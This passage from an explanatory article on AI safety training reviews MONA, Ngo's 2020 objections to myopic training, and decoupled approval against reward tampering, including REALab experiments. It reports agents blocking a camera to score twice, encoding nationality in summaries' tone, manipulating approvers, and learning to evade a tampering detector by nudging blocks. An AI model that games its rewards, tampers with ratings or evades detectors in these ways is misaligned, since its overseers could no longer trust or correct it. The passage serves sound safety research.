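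A fourth environment showed no such contrast. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents did try, for example by opening at either 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they could afford. But they settled into ordinary competitive bidding under both methods, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once. The language model results therefore come from tasks of only two steps.

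### When the approver's forecasts are learned

The forecasts in the camera task came from a perfect solution, which no real approver has. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts, a fully short-sighted agent behaved as intended less consistently. Letting the agent optimize over more steps restored good performance, and even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well without hacking. With no forecasts at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than with very noisy forecasts, so bad approval can be less safe than no approval.

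Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took this further by training an approval model made of two simple classifiers. One predicts how likely a move is to belong to the intended behavior, and the other predicts how likely it is to belong to a hack. The approval is the difference between the two predictions. Heath also built versions with noisy and deliberately wrong approval, and tried horizons of one and four steps. The table compares the best learned version with the neural network results that Farquhar and colleagues released.

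| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

None of the learned versions returned to frequent hacking, but an agent that fails at nearly everything would also fail to hack. Heath raises this problem and treats the results as a pilot. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent, honest agent or one that blocked the camera. The experiment shows that the approval model needs to be good enough to teach the task, but it provides very little evidence about whether MONA stays safe when approval is imperfect.

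### Manipulation within a step

MONA doesn't prevent flattery or a single command that overwrites the current score, because both raise the reward in the same step. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, which needs no preparation in the earlier step. The penalty for long programs limited this. Lindner told Filan that it happened more often under ordinary training, though MONA isn't meant to fix it.

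The longer a step is, the more room the agent has to build a misleading case or carry out a whole scheme before anyone rates it. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can react to, so it could be one chat message, one web request or an entire report. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the approver can evaluate accurately and that is safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, that step might be very short, and nobody knows how short.

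Shorter steps also give the approver more to rate, and each rating depends more on a forecast and less on anything the approver can see. A developer can instead keep the steps short and give each one credit for the next M steps, which ranges from MONA at the smallest M to ordinary training at the largest. In the camera task, raising M made the agent better at finishing the task but also more likely to hack. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking started at a higher M. A safe horizon is therefore shorter than the simplest manipulative plan. Developers seldom know the length of that plan, so they have to guess cautiously.

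MONA is best suited to countering manipulation that raises reward gradually. Heath mentions recommendation systems that slowly shift what users want until those users are easier to engage. Uesato and colleagues give a similar example, a personal assistant that makes its user more inclined to give high ratings. With MONA, the agent isn't rewarded for a nudge today that raises ratings next month, although it is still rewarded if the user enjoys the nudge today.

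### Approval that depends on results

The protection disappears if the approver's forecast comes from watching what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the language model decide on the loan from each summary, then using the resulting score as approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its future self, because a different model made the decision. But it learned that this model reacted to tone, and it again encoded nationality in the summary's sentiment.

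They list six ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe:

| How the approver forms the rating | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Misjudges a step that only looks useful |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a successful hack and reports only success |
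| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the score | The agent nudges them into completing the hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses the score | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the score | Same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting usefulness will often be the right choice. The approver can take months to make a prediction, because the ratings are used for training and aren't needed while the agent is working.

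This conflicts with other ways of helping an approver. Christiano suggested letting his imagined approver judge with hindsight, and a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues would reduce flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome of each answer. Hindsight can expose bad advice that sounded good, but it also allows steps to be rewarded for producing a misleading outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on foresight and use other methods against flattery. That is sensible if long manipulative plans are the main danger, but the experiments on today's chatbots mostly found manipulation within one or two turns.

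### Good plans that nobody foresees

AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol initially looked like a blunder to top players. An approver who rated it before seeing the rest of the game would probably have given it a low rating, and MONA would have trained the program to avoid it. This problem is hard to avoid, because a brilliant step that the approver can't understand looks much like the setup for a hack.

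MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its approver at the task. If the approver correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each situation, the agent picks the step after which the expert would do best. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator only equals the expert. If the approver instead predicted how well a perfect player would do, the agent would be optimal. These results are about the measured reward, so they don't guarantee better work by the true standard.

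In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that the loss in performance would outweigh the benefit. They proposed it for agents capable enough to hide what they do, and for special cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

### The argument over short-sighted training

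Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the general approach five years earlier in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). His practical complaint is that the approver has to work out which actions are good. Ordinary training only requires someone to recognize a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply, but a trainer using myopic training has to judge the email before the reply arrives. Ngo thought that having to understand every move in advance would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

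Defenders answered that when a task takes decades, someone has to predict the consequences anyway, and they preferred that the approver do it. They also expected the approver to have help from other AI systems and therefore know more than the agent. Ngo considered a compromise in which the approver watches the whole attempt and then rates each step. He noted that if the ending fools the approver, the approver will rate every step leading up to it highly, so the compromise brings back the original problem. The loan experiment with the unchanging decision-maker later supported this worry.

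Ngo also argued that short-sighted training isn't fundamentally different. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation, then ordinary training leads to the same choices when the reward is

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

In the dinner example with γ = 1, the thorough checklist would earn 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on Sunday and the lax one 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Adding Monday's ratings of 0.7 and 1.0 gives totals of 0.8 and 0.6, which are Sunday's approvals, so the agent again writes the thorough checklist. The math is correct, but the formula works by subtracting everything the next step can earn, including the undeserved part. A developer who could subtract all of that would already have removed the reward for setting up a false rating.

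The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its training, as Ngo acknowledged. If an agent could raise its ratings at certain later moments, ordinary training would give it a reason to seek out those moments, but short-sighted training wouldn't. Ngo doubted that this would matter much, because with basic precautions an agent would be unlikely to discover tampering by chance. Agents in the later experiments discovered multi-step hacks through training, some within about 500 steps. But the researchers had designed those environments to make hacking possible, and exploiting weak tests is much easier than breaking into the training code.

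Ngo's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the opening, the approver imagines the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. The imagined propaganda may sway the approver, or the approver may notice only that the book will sell. Either way, the approver rates the opening highly, and the agent learns to plan a manipulative book. Ngo concluded that a forecast detailed enough to guide difficult work is also detailed enough to manipulate the person making it. To supervise the building of a rocket, for instance, the approver would have to know months ahead which bolts it needs.

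That conclusion is strongest when the approver simulates the agent's future output in detail. People can often judge a step without doing so. For example, an approver could ask the engineer why the rocket needs a particular bolt and check the answer without imagining the whole launch. But letting an agent explain itself gives it another chance to persuade the approver, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make hacking within a single step more likely. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said that a manipulative plan would have to look at least as good to the approver as an honest one, and that the manipulative plans an agent is likely to try by default will probably look worse.

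Both sides of the 2020 debate agreed that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. A model may have to think about long-term consequences to predict which step the approver will consider useful in the long run. Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that training on short episodes can also instill long-term goals if the developer is aiming for long-term results, and that such goals could motivate an AI system to fake good behavior during training to gain power. An agent with goals of its own might manipulate its approver even if no rating had ever rewarded it for doing so.

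## Learning from approval of actions that were not taken

Short-sighted training still rewards an action that changes its own score. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gives a simple example in the Alignment Newsletter. The developers of a personal assistant ask its user how satisfied they are, write the answers to a file and train the assistant on that file. If the assistant overwrites the file with top marks, the overwriting itself gets a top mark, and training makes the assistant more likely to do it again.

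The user could prevent this by rating each action before the assistant carries it out, but then the assistant would have to wait for the user at every step.

Uesato and colleagues avoid the wait with a method they call decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It carries out one, and the approver rates the other. Training uses only that rating. The agent may still overwrite the file occasionally, but the false top mark then goes to whichever action the approver was asked to rate.

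### Why the tampering cancels out

The proof uses a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, a model that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) developed for studying tampering. It adds two functions to the usual description of situations, actions and true rewards. A feedback function gives the approver's honest answer to a query, such as "how good would this action be?" A corruption function determines what the agent receives, based on that answer and the situation that the agent's last action produced. The developer chooses the feedback function but not the corruption function. The agent never sees the true rewards, which are used only to evaluate it.

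Within this model, a version of decoupled approval based on policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, repeats four steps:

1. Draw an action a from the policy π and carry it out.
2. Draw an action k from the same policy, independently of a, and ask the approver to rate it.
3. Read the recorded rating, r(k) + c. Here, r(k) is the approver's honest rating, and c is whatever tampering has added.
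4. Change the policy's parameters by α × (r(k) + c) × ∇ ln π(k).

The number α is a small step size, and ∇ ln π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Ordinary training on approval is the same except that k is always the action the agent took.

Uesato and colleagues assume that c can depend on a but not on k, so tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Leaving out the step size, the average change is then

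E[(r(k) + c) ∇ ln π(k)] = E[r(k) ∇ ln π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ ln π(k)]

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent. Its second factor is always zero:

E[∇ ln π(k)] = Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't alter their sum. That leaves only the first term, the change that honest ratings would have produced. In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the split isn't valid and the agent learns to seek out a large c.

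### A button that adds ten points

Suppose an agent can either do honest work, which the approver rates 1, or press a button, which the approver rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the system records at that step. Ordinary training records 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so the agent learns to press.

Under decoupled approval, an agent that presses 20% of the time produces four combinations:

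| Carried out | Rated | Share of steps | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 64% | 1 |
| Work | Press | 16% | 0 |
| Press | Work | 16% | 11 |
| Press | Press | 4% | 10 |

The average recorded rating is 3 for work and 2 for pressing. Work's average stays 1 higher however often the agent presses the button, because pressing raises both averages equally. A single update can still favor pressing, as it does when the agent presses the button and also asks about pressing. These errors cancel out only over many steps, so large corruptions make learning noisier.

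The agent in Shah's example overwrites its ratings instead of adding to them, which doesn't quite fit the assumption. The conclusion still holds if overwriting affects only the current rating. When the agent overwrites with probability p, an action's average recorded rating is (1 − p) times its honest rating plus p times the top mark. Better actions still get higher average ratings, though the gap shrinks as p grows. If overwriting once corrupts every later rating, the gap disappears and the agent can't learn anything more.

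The cancellation also depends on the learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues built a second version with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. How often the agent takes each action changes during training, and this causes a problem. In the invented example below, the agent presses 90% of the time for 100 steps, then 10% of the time for the next 100. In each period, it asks about pressing as often as it presses.

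| | Times work is rated | Average for work | Times pressing is rated | Average for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing 90% of the time | 10 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Pressing 10% of the time | 90 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Both periods, simple average | 100 | 2.8 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Both periods, corrected average | 100 | 6 | 100 | 5 |

Work has the higher average rating in each period, but pressing the button has a far higher average overall because most of its ratings come from the period when the button was inflating all ratings. The correction weights each rating by 1 divided by the probability of asking about that action, which recovers the true gap of 1 between the two actions.

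Uesato and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with the same ratings and ten-point bonus. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs favored honest work more than 80% of the time. Only 15 did without it, and none did when the agent asked about the action it had just taken. An algorithm can therefore learn to tamper even though the action it asks about at any given step has no effect on the corruption.

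### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The assumption that tampering affects every rating equally is convenient, but a developer has to assume something about how ratings are corrupted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or its owners really want it to shower. If it bakes cakes instead, the cake reading might be the false one. The paper proves that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst agent.

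They trace the difficulty to a standard agent learning the reward of a situation only by being in it, which leaves the agent no other evidence to check an inflated reward against. Their solution, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q situations distort what the robot hears, it can learn the true rewards as long as it hears about each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. More than 2q places are enough because most of their reports must be correct, as when two places out of five distort what the robot hears and the other three don't.

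For agents that can't get such reports, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilizing. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good situations are plentiful, their quantilizer's average reward is within about 0.06 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Decoupled approval applies the same principle within a single situation. The agent doesn't have to visit several places or work out which reports to trust, but the developer has to assume that tampering doesn't favor particular actions.

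### Tampering that favors itself

Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises its own ratings in particular, and they call such actions self-aggrandizing.

Suppose the button now adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it. If the agent presses it with probability p, the average recorded rating is 10p for pressing and 1 for work. Once p exceeds 10%, decoupled training reinforces pressing.

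| How often the agent presses | Ordinary training: work, press | Decoupled, bonus on every rating: work, press | Decoupled, bonus only on pressing: work, press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, 10 | 1.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| 10% | 1, 10 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 50% | 1, 10 | 6, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 90% | 1, 10 | 10, 9 | 1, 9 |

The outcome therefore depends on how often the agent presses at the start. If the rate is below 10%, training makes pressing rarer, and if it is above 10%, training makes pressing more common until the agent does almost nothing else. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantee could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. A safe base policy helps a great deal. If an agent initially presses once in 10,000 actions, the bonus would have to exceed 10,000 points before training reinforced pressing.

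A bounded rating scale also helps. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, work gets 0.8, and tampering raises the rating of pressing from 0 to 1. If the agent presses with probability p, the average recorded rating for pressing is p, so training would favor pressing only if the agent already pressed more than 80% of the time.

Lasting effects are more dangerous. Suppose each press adds 10 to ratings of pressing at that step and the next 49, and the agent can't tell when the bonus is active. If the agent pressed only 1% of the time, the bonus would be active at about 39% of steps. Pressing would get an average rating of 3.9, compared with 1 for work, so training would reinforce it. The rate of pressing above which this happens falls from 10% without lasting effects to about 0.2% with them.

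An assistant can change its user's preferences in ways that raise the ratings of all its actions or only some of them. If the user becomes more generous with ratings in general, the effect cancels out. Kumar and colleagues also describe assistants that encourage addictive games, or persuade users that the services easiest to automate are the most important. These users would probably give high ratings to more games or services of that kind, and the change could last for months. Decoupling offers much less protection against this kind of influence.

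### Experiments with movable ratings

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, so that researchers could observe tampering. In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the rating, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block distorts the next rating, and moving the other distorts every rating for the rest of the episode.

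Uesato and colleagues' main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. The approver was a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true score. It did not specifically penalize tampering.

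The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded and honest ratings ever differed by more than 10. In the table, "coupled" means the approver rated the action the agent carried out, and "return" is the true score per episode.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
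| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with protected feedback received its rewards through a channel it couldn't influence, so it had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks. It still did so in 6% of episodes, which suggests that roughly this many disturbances are accidental. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate, and decoupled Q-learning came fairly close. Without its correction, decoupled Q-learning tampered in 19% of episodes.

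Most of the reduction in tampering came with the switch to coupled approval, before decoupling. All the approval-trained agents were short-sighted. The standard agent in these experiments used Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the approval-trained agents that also used it. The tampering rate was 78% for the standard agent, 26% with coupled approval and 12% with decoupled approval. The first drop may not be due to short-sightedness alone, because the approval-trained agents also received a different kind of feedback, which already took long-term consequences into account. The second drop is a cleaner comparison, since only the choice of which action to rate changed.

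The agents' behavior fits this explanation. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The coupled agents collected apples until their path took them near a block, then threw or carried it to raise the current rating. They didn't seek out blocks, because a short-sighted agent gains nothing from approaching one. The decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks, even those within reach.

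Each result is an average over only two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes per trained agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20%. The differences in tampering are therefore probably real for this task. The policy-gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart, since returns could vary by almost a point between runs.

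A second task, Seek-Avoid, showed no benefit from decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval-trained agent, coupled or decoupled, tampered in 1–3%. For this task, the researchers had trained the approver to penalize tampering. Without this training, the approver network tampered frequently when it played the game itself, and so did agents trained on its ratings. Shah notes that the approver doesn't have to recognize tampering, as long as it doesn't reward the actions that cause it. The approver in Seek-Avoid apparently failed to meet even this fairly weak requirement without the extra training.

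A method that doesn't rely on detecting tampering is attractive because an agent trained against a detector can learn to evade it. When an agent hadn't trained against the tampering detector, the detector caught every episode with tampering. When the researchers made the detector part of another agent's reward, that agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown in 46% of episodes.

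Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random decision problems in which tampering added the same amount to every rating. The decoupled agent earned more than 80% of the approver's own return in all of them, while the coupled agent did so in 35%. This confirms that the method works when its assumption holds. REALab is a slightly harder test because the assumption doesn't hold exactly there. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that moving the blocks can't permanently raise the ratings of one particular action, so the experiments left out the most threatening kind of self-aggrandizing tampering. They describe REALab as a valid but incomplete test, meaning that developers should worry about a method that fails in it, but a method that passes may still fail in the real world.

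### Persuasive proposals

Decoupling removes the influence of the action the agent takes, but the approver still considers the proposed action they are rating. If that proposal misleads them, the error is part of r(k) rather than c, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose the agent with the button can also write a slick progress report that is worthless but that the approver rates 3. Decoupled training then favors the report over honest work by 2 points, however often the agent presses the button. The proof assumes that the approver's ratings are accurate before any tampering, and a misleading proposal violates that assumption.

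Christiano worried most about a proposal that takes over the approver's computer as soon as they open it, and this case is worse still. Showing the proposal to the approver carries out the attack, even if the agent doesn't select it as its action. The corruption occurs every time the approver rates that proposal, and even a very rare attack gets its full undeserved rating.

Many of a chatbot's effects come from someone reading its reply, so having a person rate a reply differs little from sending it. Decoupling makes more sense for an agent that runs commands, because a person can read a command that deletes a log without losing the log.

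*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a related design called a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. The design is meant to prevent an oracle from using its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that part of the system occasionally triggers an erasure event, in which users don't see the answer. Only these hidden answers count toward the oracle's score. Because the oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden, it does best by always giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

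Suppose someone asks whether a bank will survive the month. An oracle scored on published predictions could answer "no" and turn out to be right because its answer frightened depositors into a bank run. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this, because it is scored only on answers that are kept hidden, which can't start a run. It can still give useful warnings, since it predicts what will happen if nobody acts on them.

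Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution works when a developer can check the answer against later events, without a judge. A developer can wait a month and see whether the bank survived, but someone has to read a business plan to judge whether it is good. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as closely related to counterfactual oracles. Both break the link between an output's effects and its score, but only the oracle hides the output from people while it is being scored.

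### What decoupling requires of the approver

The approver has to rate actions whose results they will never see. If an assistant drafts two emails and sends one, the approver rates the other without learning how the recipient would have replied, so they can't correct the rating with hindsight. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder than rating an action whose consequences are visible. They suggest letting AI systems help the approver, or having the agent choose among larger actions, such as moving a robot to a particular place, which people can judge more easily than individual motor commands.

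Larger actions also make decoupling more necessary. A short-sighted agent is fairly safe if every opportunity to tamper is far from the path it would take anyway. But one high-level instruction can start a long series of smaller steps, so even an agent that is behaving well may be one action away from tampering.

The approver's answers can also depend on false information from earlier actions. If an assistant has hidden a failed booking, its user rates every later proposal believing that the trip is going ahead. This false belief can change how the proposals rank, because it makes "buy a guidebook" look better and "try another hotel" look worse.

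Collecting human approval would take far too long at the scale of these experiments. Each agent trained for about 100 million steps, and a person who rated one step every ten seconds would need more than 30 years without a break to rate a single agent's steps. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so training with far less feedback may be possible. The agent could also learn from an approval model, but that model's errors would then become part of r(k), where decoupling can't remove them.

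Decoupling also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering the first time; it only keeps training from reinforcing the tampering afterward. Shah notes that REALab undoes the damage by resetting the world after each episode, but a reset may not be possible once an assistant has rewritten its own reward code. Decoupling is therefore better suited to tampering that does a little damage each time. Shah adds that a more advanced agent, which reasons about what to do instead of learning only from experience, might never tamper if it had no incentive to. That is plausible, but decoupling's guarantee covers only what training rewards. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could still learn to tamper in situations unlike those it trained on.

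### Language models

No published work seems to have trained a language model with decoupled approval. The MONA experiments used language models, but they tested short-sighted training and used ratings of the steps the models actually took.

Standard RLHF already partly separates the model from its raters. The language model trains against a fixed approval model, so an answer it writes during training can't change anyone's mood or overwrite a file of ratings. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about learning from data collected in advance, which leaves little or no opportunity for tampering. But they expect developers to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment, which brings the opportunity back. *How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Is Exploited to Optimize Misaligned Biases* (2026) argues that the structure of RLHF does let a model influence its own training,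 and reports that existing remedies fail to prevent this without making its answers worse.

Decoupling would probably be most useful for agents that use tools and keep learning from the people they work for. At each step, such an agent could sample two commands, run one and send the other to the approver. This takes little extra compute, and the approver gives no more ratings than before. But the approver would have to judge a command without seeing its output, which in long technical tasks is often the best evidence of whether the command was a good idea.
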